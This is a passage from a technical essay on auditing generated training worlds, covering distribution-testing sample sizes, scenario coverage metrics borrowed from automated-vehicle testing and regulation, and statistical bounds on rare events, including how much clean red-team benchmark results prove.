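If the auditor sorts worlds into $k$ types, the number of samples needed to distinguish $P = Q$ from a difference of at least $\epsilon$ is known up to a constant factor. The difference is measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. An auditor who knows every probability in $Q$ needs on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\epsilon^2$ samples from $P$. If the auditor has only samples from both distributions, the order rises to the larger of $k^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$ and $\sqrt{k}/\epsilon^2$ from each, as Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*.

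For every type $i$ that appears at all, their test compares its count in one sample, $a_i$, with its count in the other, $b_i$. The total can be written as

$$Z = \sum_{i} \left[\frac{(a_i - b_i)^2}{a_i + b_i} - 1\right]$$

A type that appears once in total contributes zero. A type that appears twice contributes +1 if both appearances are in the same sample and −1 if each sample has one. These cases are equally likely when the distributions match, so they cancel out on average, while a difference between the distributions raises $Z$. The test therefore works without estimating each type's probability, but it needs enough worlds for types to repeat.

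Both results concern exact equality, which no generator will achieve. A more useful test would accept a generator that is close enough to the intended distribution and reject one that is too far from it. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a test can need far more samples, with the number growing almost in proportion to the number of types. The table gives the leading terms for $\epsilon = 0.2$ without the constant factors, so it shows how the requirements grow but not how many samples are needed.

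| Task | 10,000 types | 1,000,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Test equality with a known $Q$ | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Test equality when both are sampled | 4,000 | 85,500 |
| Tell a difference under 0.1 from one over 0.2, known $Q$ (lower bound) | 9,300 | 480,000 |
| Estimate the whole distribution | 250,000 | 25,000,000 |

By this measure, the company's 1,000 recorded kitchens are too few for 10,000 types, and generating more worlds doesn't add recorded kitchens. With 100 broader types, the figure in the second row would fall to about 250. But broad types hide differences within them. If "gas stove, narrow aisle" is a single type, the test can't detect that all the generated stoves stand on the left.

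### Differences that matter for training

A statistically significant difference can be trivial. If the survey established that 40% of homes have gas stoves and 39% of 10,000 generated kitchens had them, the p-value would be about 0.04. But the missing percentage point would hardly change what the robot learns. The size of a difference is therefore more useful than the p-value, though even a large difference may not harm training.

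Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a language model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the others. ALFWorld simulates household chores, and SciWorld has similar tasks set in a laboratory. The model's success rate in SciWorld was 18.0% before training. It fell to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, but only to 13.0% after training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes. An auditor who chose between these two training environments by their resemblance to SciWorld would have picked ALFWorld, the worse one.

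The team then added irrelevant details to the training observations, such as the color of a wall. A classifier could easily use these details to tell the altered worlds from the originals, yet average success in the other environments rose in all six set-ups, by 6% to 43% of its previous level. Liu and colleagues call their evidence on which environments transfer best indicative rather than conclusive, since it comes from one model and four environments. The evidence is still enough to show that an auditor shouldn't treat distance from the reference as a measure of training value.

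A tiny difference can also matter. In 10,000 training kitchens, the robot would encounter about ten with a fire on the floor. The classifier test would almost certainly miss them, but if the simulated flames do no damage, the robot could learn to drive through fire.

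## Coverage of a written specification, as in vehicle testing

A written specification can include conditions too rare for a two-sample test to detect. The kitchen company could list "fire on the floor" and check whether any of its worlds includes it. Developers of automated vehicles already work this way because they have to test cars in conditions that their recorded drives seldom contain.

### Operating conditions and scenarios

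The specification starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions the makers designed the vehicle to drive in. An ODD might include motorways in daylight and light rain, and exclude snow. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary in three groups: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as surrounding traffic. An ODD sets limits but, unlike an intended distribution, does not specify how often each condition should occur.

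A test also needs events, which engineers describe at several levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in front of the automated vehicle". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, for example a gap of 5 to 50 meters and a speed difference of 0 to 40 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say 12 meters and 20 km/h, so that a simulator can run it. A prompt for a world generator closely resembles a functional scenario, except that the generator sets the concrete values.

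Another standard, ISO 34502, describes how to use such scenarios to evaluate safety. Engineers start from what can go wrong with perception, traffic or vehicle control, derive critical scenarios from it, and test the system in each. This gives them a reason for every scenario, but they still need a way to tell whether they have enough scenarios.

### Three ways to count

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) draw on earlier work in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* to argue that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometers driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide by, and 100% coverage of concrete scenarios isn't achievable because there are practically infinitely many.

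The simplest measure that meets both conditions is the share of listed attribute values that appear at least once. Suppose the kitchen company lists ten attributes, such as stove type and lighting, with five values each. Five kitchens can cover all 50 values if no two share a value for any attribute. The company would then score 100% after testing almost none of the possible combinations.

A stricter measure is the share of combinations that appear, usually combinations of two or three values.

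Both measures count a common condition the same as a rare one. Coverage weighted by exposure instead adds up how much real use the covered conditions account for. If condition $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of real driving, then

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \sum_{i\ \text{seen}} w_i$$

In an invented example, a specification lists five driving conditions. Dry days make up 70% of driving, dry nights 20%, wet days 7%, wet nights 2.5% and snow 0.5%. A test set with only the two dry conditions covers 40% of the list but 90% of the driving. A set with only the other three covers more of the list, at 60%, even though those conditions make up just 10% of the driving.

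Weighting by exposure can understate the danger of rare conditions. If crashes were 20 times as frequent per mile in snow as in other conditions, snow would account for about 9% of crashes but only 0.5% of driving. An auditor could weight by expected harm instead, although harm estimates are least reliable for rare conditions. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard on evaluating scenarios, includes frequency, criticality and complexity among its criteria.

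### Scenarios from 109,986 vehicles

De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated one, called the ego vehicle, which gave 109,986 short records. Software found about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle". It also attached 18 tags describing the surrounding vehicles, such as "truck" or "decelerating".

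Their first measure checks whether every tag appears in every category at least $n$ times. If there are $m$ combinations of a tag with a category, and $s_j$ scenarios show combination $j$, then

$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min\left(1, \frac{s_j}{n}\right)$$

The minimum stops a common combination from making up for a rare one. The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 combinations. The rarest appeared 12 times, so coverage was 100% for $n = 10$. For $n = 100$, nine combinations fell short, and coverage calculated from the published counts is about 96.6%.

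Besides comparing the scenarios with a specification, De Gelder and colleagues tested how completely the scenarios describe the driving data they came from. Only about 75% of the moments in the data belonged to any scenario. In the rest, the ego vehicle often had no other vehicle near it, or none doing anything on the list. The researchers note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%.

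Adding that category would be reasonable, but it also shows how easily a broad label can raise a score. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else, would be enough to cover every moment. The score also rises when software detects scenarios that aren't there.

Another of their measures counts vehicles instead of moments. The scenarios covered every vehicle that came within 10 meters ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane. At 15 meters they missed some, mostly in traffic jams, where the second car ahead is close but is not part of any listed scenario. Coverage dropped substantially when the researchers included neighboring lanes.

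The kitchen company could check its list of world types against its 1,000 recorded kitchens in the same way. If the list described only 75% of the footage, the company would need to revise it before using it to judge the generator.

None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or pedestrians, so the 100% result does not measure coverage of rain or night driving. De Gelder and colleagues expect a real application to need many more tags and categories.

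### Covering every pair

Ten attributes with five values each have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, full combinations. The company's 10,000 kitchens could cover at most about 0.1% of them. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer kitchens. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations. Each kitchen covers 45 of these, so at least 25 kitchens are needed to cover all 1,125.

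Software testers call a set that includes every pair a covering array of strength 2. An array of strength 3 includes every combination of three values. The table compares these minimums with what 100 random kitchens would cover on average if every value were equally likely.

| What to cover | Number of combinations | Minimum by counting | Covered by 100 random kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 5 | almost 100% |
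| Pairs | 1,125 | 25 | 98.3% |
| Triples | 15,000 | 125 | 55% |
| All ten attributes | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 0.001% |

The minimum of 25 kitchens is not quite achievable here. Every pair of values would have to appear exactly once, so no two kitchens could share more than one value. Each value would appear in five kitchens, so any given kitchen would share each of its ten values with four others. Those would have to be 40 different kitchens, but only 24 others exist. The same argument rules out 25 whenever there are more than six attributes. For ten attributes, a few dozen kitchens are enough.

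The random kitchens cover pairs well only because the example makes all values equally likely. If two independent features each appear in 1% of a generator's kitchens, they appear together in one kitchen in 10,000, and a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing the pair. The company could request the pair directly, but requests can fail. If the generator gets each requested attribute right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce a requested pair only about 90% of the time. The company would have to label the finished kitchens, see which pairs are missing and request those again.

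A test set that covers every pair of values can still miss some combinations of three. The generator in the earlier example made only kitchens with none or exactly two of a gas stove, a narrow aisle and a child. Four of its kitchens were enough to cover every pair of values, but it never made a kitchen with all three features.

### Covering arrays in Tev

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) already applies this requirement to a collection of 1,170 environments, built to train agents on long computing tasks such as repairing a retailer's damaged sales database. Each environment comes from a program that builds a correct version of the data and then corrupts chosen parts of it. Coding agents write the program once, and each new environment then takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and no calls to a language model.

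The team labels every environment on 19 axes, including the type of corruption, the tools needed and the stage of the workflow. For each of the 171 pairs of axes, every valid pair of values has to appear in at least one environment. To fill gaps, the system repeatedly picks the program, random seed and size that would add the most missing pairs. It counts only environments that have passed quality checks toward coverage.

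Hu and colleagues introduced the rule to prevent template locking, in which a collection looks balanced on every axis but the values always occur in the same few combinations. For example, missing records might appear only in spreadsheets and duplicate records only in databases. An agent could then learn to check each file type for only one kind of fault.

The rule depends on the choice of axes. Hu and colleagues consider five axes the most important for training because they change what the agent must repair, how, or through which files. Other axes record details such as the license class of the source material, and the rule counts a pair that includes a license class the same as one that combines a corruption with a tool. The coverage also applies only to tasks that passed an earlier filter, which excluded tasks involving live services, audio or vision, as well as open-ended improvement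 tasks.

Pairwise coverage doesn't set proportions either, since one environment is enough to cover each pair. The team therefore reports balance separately, using the effective number of categories from the discussion of Vendi scores. Across seven domains, the balance is 0.91 out of 1, equivalent to about 6.4 equally common domains. Agents trained on the collection improved substantially on outside benchmarks, but those gains combine the effects of the environments, a new reward and the training method, so they don't show how much the covering array contributed.

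### Covering the branches of a task

The list can also start from the decisions an agent has to make. *LogicEnvGen*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has a language model divide a household task into independent subtasks and draw a decision tree for each. A branch might depend on whether a window is open. Every path through a tree is a condition to cover, and the system builds 3D homes that together include all the paths.

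The system selects a small set of path combinations in which each path appears at least once, because building a home for every combination would quickly become impractical. In one example from the paper, this reduces the number of homes from 12 to 4.

The tests used 50 household tasks, each with one correct robot policy and three faulty ones. A generated home counts as useful if a faulty policy fails in it. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the language model, the results were:

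| Method | Decision paths covered | Faulty policies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 37.07% | 24.67% |
| IFG | 91.78% | 89.33% |
| LogicEnvGen | 98.97% | 92.67% |

Holodeck, an earlier scene generator, produced homes that passed every physical check, so poor visual or physical quality doesn't explain its low coverage. But it seems to have supplied only one home per task, since its path coverage was identical with three different language models and its rates of valid homes are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 homes. Much of the gap may therefore come from the number of homes. IFG, a general method for making a language model's output more varied, is the fairer comparison, and LogicEnvGen's lead over it is small. But IFG needed nearly twice as much simulation time to check a policy, because many of its homes tested the same paths.

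The faults also suit the measure, because they include missing branches and branches the robot can never reach, which a search through decision paths should find. A robot that follows the right branch but grips a glass too hard would still pass the test.

When Wang and colleagues built homes for every combination instead of the selected set, path coverage stayed at 98.97% but detection rose to 94%. The increase represents two more of the 150 faulty policies, too few to settle whether combinations matter here. They also acknowledge that the language model can omit decisions from its trees, and that the method is poorly suited to tasks with continuous states or strict sequences.

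### Rare events from driving world models

A list of test conditions is of little use if nobody can produce them. Test drivers can't produce a tornado on demand, and simulators built by hand need someone to model each new object. Neural world generators can avoid both problems. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3 to produce matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

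The announcement's evidence of realism was mainly sample videos. These can show that a scene looks right, but a driving test also requires the scene to respond correctly. A scene labeled "flooded road" counts toward coverage even if the simulated car drives through a meter of water without slowing down.

For common events, a developer can check the model's response against recorded drives. For a cut-in, the developer can start the model from the first seconds of a recording, feed in the actions the real car took, and compare what the model generates with what happened. No company has many recordings of elephants, so this check is weakest for the events engineers most need a generator to supply. A good match on cut-ins is some evidence that the model has learned how vehicles move, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how an animal would react to headlights.

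### Rules on simulation evidence

Regulators now accept simulation, with conditions, as part of the evidence for an automated vehicle. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the two forms these rules take. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while a Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

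The binding version, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

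Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main provisions. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough. The quoted text sets no percentage, and Foretellix expects targets to vary with the ODD, so a figure such as 95% coverage could mean very different things for two manufacturers.

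Simulators must themselves meet credibility criteria, according to UN News. A June proposal for the non-binding version, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. For a neural generator, that would mean stating which weather, objects and interactions have been checked. Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules, but GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

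The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, including criteria for judging virtual tests, but it limited most approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission called it appropriate to lift that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and added a list of required tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. In one test, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or near the bottom of a ramp.

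According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how these vehicles behave. By October, the Department of Transportation was setting out a path from limited to broader deployment (Garner-Bunch, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, 2026).

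### Conditions nobody listed

The EU parking test shows how whoever writes a list of tests can limit what the tests reveal. The regulation defines the object that testers place in the car's path as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. Passing confirms the manufacturer's claim, but the test can't reveal that the car overlooks a crawling child if the manufacturer specified a larger object. The approval authority can still request further scenarios from within the operational design domain (ODD).

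Every measure in this section has the same problem, because each is a percentage of a total that someone has to define. If the kitchen company leaves glass doors off its list, a generator that never produces one can still reach 100% coverage of values, pairs and triples. A narrower list also makes a high score easier to reach. Skoglund (2025) says that judging whether a set of tests sufficiently covers an ODD is still a challenge. The ODD may itself leave out conditions that the vehicle will meet on the road, and de Gelder and colleagues leave measuring that gap to future work.

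Outside reviewers can catch some omissions. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, would state explicitly that assessors under the UN rules may identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them.

The industry's reply is that a system doesn't need to have practiced every situation. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020), a set of slides on vehicle approval, presents the argument that with sufficient coverage of known scenarios, the system can be expected to handle unknown ones. This is plausible, since a car that brakes for cyclists, deer and rolling tires will probably brake for an elephant too. A developer can test the claim by withholding a tenth of the listed conditions from development and checking how the system handles them. Success would be evidence of generalization, but only to conditions that someone was able to name.

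The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers remove known hazards by changing the design or restricting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive. They look for unknown hazards with methods such as random simulation, long road trials or a directed search for failures, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Road trials alone can't establish this, because it takes an enormous number of miles to show that serious crashes are rare.

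Monitoring after release can reveal conditions that the specification missed. The UN rules require manufacturers to keep tracking how their vehicles perform, and they require the vehicles to store safety-relevant data. The kitchen company could likewise have its robots record near misses, then add each new condition to the specification and generate worlds that contain it. The company would add glass doors after a robot first hit one, provided that the robot registered the collision and the company recognized the cause.

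## What a sample free of rare events can prove

Suppose the kitchen company wants to know how often its generator produces kitchens with gas leaks. It draws 10,000 kitchens at the prompt frequencies it uses in training, and its staff check every one and find no leaks. The estimated rate is zero, but a generator that produced a leak in one of every 20,000 kitchens on average would still produce no leaks in about 61% of samples this size.

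### The rule of three

If each kitchen has a leak with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ kitchens contain no leak is $(1-p)^n$. The company looks for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 kitchens it gives 0.0003, or about one kitchen in 3,300. At any higher rate, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no cases, so the company can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

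If each training episode uses a new kitchen, a leak rate of 0.0003 would produce about 300,000 leaks in a billion episodes. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million kitchens without a leak. At Agent World Model's cost of about $570 per thousand environments, generating them would cost about $1.7 million, excluding inspection. No finite sample can lower the bound to zero, because the 
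probability of seeing no leaks, $(1-p)^n$, is above zero for every $p$ below 1.

The rule of three is a special case of the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound. If the sample contains $k$ leaks, the bound is the leak rate at which a sample of that size would contain $k$ or fewer 5% of the time. One leak in 10,000 kitchens gives a bound of about 0.00047, and two give 0.00063.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to accept or reject agents without seeing their internal workings. It allows a failure rate of at most 5% and runs 10,000 episodes in many of its test conditions. One agent driving a simulated car failed in 4.31% of episodes in one condition and passed, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 4.82%. In another condition it failed in 4.59% of episodes and did not pass, because the bound was 5.12%. Both bounds include an allowance for testing 12 conditions.

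The 5% limit is a choice about how much risk to accept, and it can't be derived from statistics alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares such a limit to aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and recommends that regulators set the limit before testing begins. The tester can then calculate the required sample size in advance.

Settling the plan early also prevents the subtler error of redrawing samples until one has no leaks. If the true leak rate is 0.0003 and the company replaces every sample of 10,000 kitchens that contains a leak, it has a better than even chance of getting a clean sample within 14 tries.

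### Types nobody named

The rule of three applies to a single event that the company named before drawing the sample. An auditor may also worry about kinds of kitchen that nobody thought to name.

If every kitchen belongs to exactly one type, at most $1/p$ types can have a probability of $p$ or more, because all the probabilities add up to 1. A sample of $n$ kitchens misses any one of these types with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. The chance of missing at least one of them can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

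$$\Pr(\text{some type with probability} \ge p \text{ is unseen}) \le \frac{1}{p}(1-p)^n$$

With $n$ = 10,000 and $p$ = 0.001, this is 1,000 × 0.000045, or about 0.045. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that its sample includes every type that makes up at least 0.1% of the output. It doesn't need a list of types, but it does have to fix its rule for sorting kitchens into types before seeing the sample. Someone still has to notice the unusual kitchens among the 10,000.

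| Rate to rule out | Clean worlds needed for one named event | Worlds needed to see every type this common | Occurrences in a billion episodes at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 122,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 16.8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 23.7 billion | 1 |

The argument changes if types can overlap. One kitchen can have a gas leak, a wet floor and a child, so more than $1/p$ features can each have probability $p$. For overlapping features, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) bounds the maximum unseen probability, which is the probability of the most common feature that has not yet appeared.

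If the number of possible features $M$ is known, a simple bound with 95% confidence is

$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}$$

The kitchen specification in the discussion of vehicle testing had 1,125 pairs of values. If some of those pairs never appear in 10,000 random kitchens, the company can conclude that each missing pair has a rate of at most about 0.001.

This formula corrects for all 1,125 pairs even if only three are missing from the sample. Replacing 1,125 with 3 would give a bound of 0.0004, but Colombi and colleagues warn that this bound would not have the stated confidence level, because the sample determined which pairs to bound. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a valid method that avoids correcting for the whole list when each observation belongs to a single type.

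Often nobody knows how many features are possible. Colombi and colleagues prove that the sample size and confidence level alone then can't give a useful bound on how common an unseen feature could be, because a generator might have so many separate features that even a large sample would miss a common one by chance. Their bound also uses the average number of features per observation. If the kitchens average 20 features each, the bound for a sample of 10,000 is about 0.0013, only slightly weaker than the 0.001 for types that don't overlap.

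They applied the method to mutations in tumors. New mutations kept appearing at an almost constant rate as the number of patients grew, so the catalog was far from complete. But in the four cancers they show, the upper bound on the share of patients with any given unseen mutation was below 5%, and for breast cancer it was close to 1%. A similar result for kitchens would rule out any single common omission. The combined probability of everything unseen, called the missing mass, could still be large. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds this total as testing proceeds.

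### Missed leaks, similar kitchens and new prompts

So far the staff have recognized every leak. If a detector finds only a share $s$ of them, the chance that a kitchen contains a leak the detector finds is $ps$, and the bound on $p$ becomes

$$\frac{3}{ns}$$

Gas is invisible, so a video detector may depend on a hissing sound or a sudden flame. If it finds half of the leaks, the bound doubles to 0.0006. Gemini 4 Argon found roughly that share of anomalies in the 3D inspection test described earlier. If the detector can't recognize leaks at all, $s$ is zero and the clean sample provides no evidence about them.

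*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends measuring this sensitivity with a positive control, a case the tester knows has the problem. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such controls, but almost none publish the detection rate. The kitchen company could plant leaks in 50 kitchens. If the detector finds 45, the estimate of $s$ is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 80%. Using that lower bound raises the limit on leaks to about 0.0004. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the final figure is at least 90% rather than 95%. The calculation also assumes that the planted leaks are as hard to spot as the generator's own.

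Similar kitchens weaken the bound in another way. If the company draws $m$ kitchens from each prompt and the correlation between two kitchens from the same prompt is $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a sample contains ten kitchens from each of 1,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.1 between kitchens from the same prompt reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 5,300 and raises the bound to about 0.0006. If all ten kitchens from each prompt were identical, the effective sample size would be 1,000 and the bound would be 0.003. Kaur calls this correction a first-order heuristic and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

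Extra rollouts don't solve this problem, since 10,000 runs through one kitchen provide little information about other kitchens. GS and colleagues keep their episodes independent by resetting the simulator to a new random state each time. The company can do the equivalent by drawing a new prompt and new random numbers for every kitchen.

The company may also change its prompts after the audit. The leak rate is an average over prompts, so if no prompt becomes more than $c$ times as frequent as before, the rate can't rise by more than a factor of $c$. If farmhouse kitchens rise from 30% of the prompts to 70% and apartments fall from 70% to 30%, $c$ is 7/3 and the bound rises to 0.0007. If the company adds a prompt that was not in the audit, $c$ is infinite and the old sample gives no bound. With the 30/70 swap, a correlation of 0.1 and a detector that finds half of the leaks, the bound would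 be about 0.0027, nine times the original.

Small changes to a test environment can greatly change how often an agent fails. One of GS and colleagues' agents for the simulated car failed in 19.5% of episodes with the standard layout and 90.9% after they mildly randomized the layout. A tight bound on the failure rate with the standard layout would not have helped estimate the rate with the randomized one.

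An update to the generator can make an old sample irrelevant, even if the update fixes a fault and the prompts stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable it can make a program. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

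### Flight hours and road miles

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure could kill people. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

They asked what a tester could conclude after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program will run for another $t$ hours is

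$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

This probability equals one half when $t = t_0$. A tester who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 110,000 years.

Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

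Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure calculation to automated cars. With human drivers, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

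Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would be informative. For deaths, the report concludes that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before cars go on sale. Strigini (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that the calculation assumes the car and how people use it stay the same. That is hard to arrange over 12.5 years when developers keep changing the software.

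A world generator could supply 275 million simulated miles much sooner, but they would bound the death rate only in the generated worlds.

### Clean results in AI evaluations

Kaur uses similar calculations for red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make an AI model produce harmful output. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95% bound on its harm rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of answering all of them harmlessly.

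The same result can be strong evidence about common harms and weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is $p$ and that it is half of $p$. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

For 520 prompts and $p$ = 1%, this is about 0.07, so the odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. For $p$ = 0.1%, it is 0.77, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3. By the same formula, the company's 10,000 clean kitchens shift the odds by a factor of about 4.5 in favor of a leak rate of 0.00015 over 0.0003.

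If a harm's rate is either 1 in 100,000 or half that, it takes about 460,000 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

A more revealing test could provide some evidence. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produced no harm, on a benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence. A campaign counts as a single trial even if it contains a hundred attempts,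 because the testers choose each attempt based on the result of the last.

Even if a model produces no harmful outputs on a very large benchmark, a different prompt might still elicit one. Likewise, finding no leaks in the company's sample doesn't show that its generator can't produce one if someone prompts for it.

### Exact analysis of part of the space

Worlds made of code allow another approach, because an analyst can sometimes prove that a whole class of cases is safe. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine such proofs with sampling. Suppose a proof covers everything except a region with probability $w$, and failures in that region occur at rate $p_R$. The overall failure rate is then $w\,p_R$. To show that it is below a target $\tau$, the tester needs only

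$$n_R = \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

clean runs inside the region. For a target of one in a billion, sampling alone takes three billion clean runs. If the proof leaves one case in a thousand unresolved, three million are enough, and if it leaves one in a million, 3,000 are enough.

The kitchen company might prove that its code can't produce a leak in a kitchen with an electric stove. Since 25% of its kitchens have gas stoves, it could then bound the overall leak rate at one in a million by inspecting 750,000 gas kitchens and finding no leaks, instead of inspecting three million kitchens of all kinds. The saving is modest because the proof doesn't rule out leaks in a quarter of the kitchens.

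The company would also need gas kitchens that are typical of the ones its normal prompts produce. Asking for a gas stove in the prompt could change the rest of the kitchen, including how often it has a leak. The safe method is to generate three million kitchens as usual and discard those with electric stoves, which leaves fewer kitchens to inspect but no fewer to generate. Ray and Thakkar's tool avoids this extra generation because the exact distribution of a program's inputs is known, so the tool can draw directly from the unresolved region. Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling, can also reduce the work.

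In one test, the tool needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program met a reliability threshold. When the failure rate was very close to the threshold, ordinary sampling could not decide within 200,000 runs. Across 126 programs from a standard collection, the tool found the exact rate for 59, although ordinary sampling gave a narrower interval for 62. The researchers excluded 158 of the original collection's 601 programs because those programs used features the tool can't analyze, such as pointers and decimal numbers. A generated shop with a database would probably be too complicated for the tool, and a kitchen generated frame by frame has no rules in code to analyze.

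A proof also applies only to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. Even if the company proves that its code never sets a variable called "leak" to true, a burner could still have its valve open and no flame.

### Prior knowledge and assumptions about structure

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and Littlewood and Strigini show how much that prior knowledge would have to contribute. Suppose a tester wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for 1,000 hours. In the simplest version of their model, the tester's prior confidence must be equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free operation, and the test supplies the remaining thousandth of the evidence.

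A developer's past record seldom justifies that much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, and the tester began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If ten earlier generators met the leak target, the next one would have an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. This assumes the new generator resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

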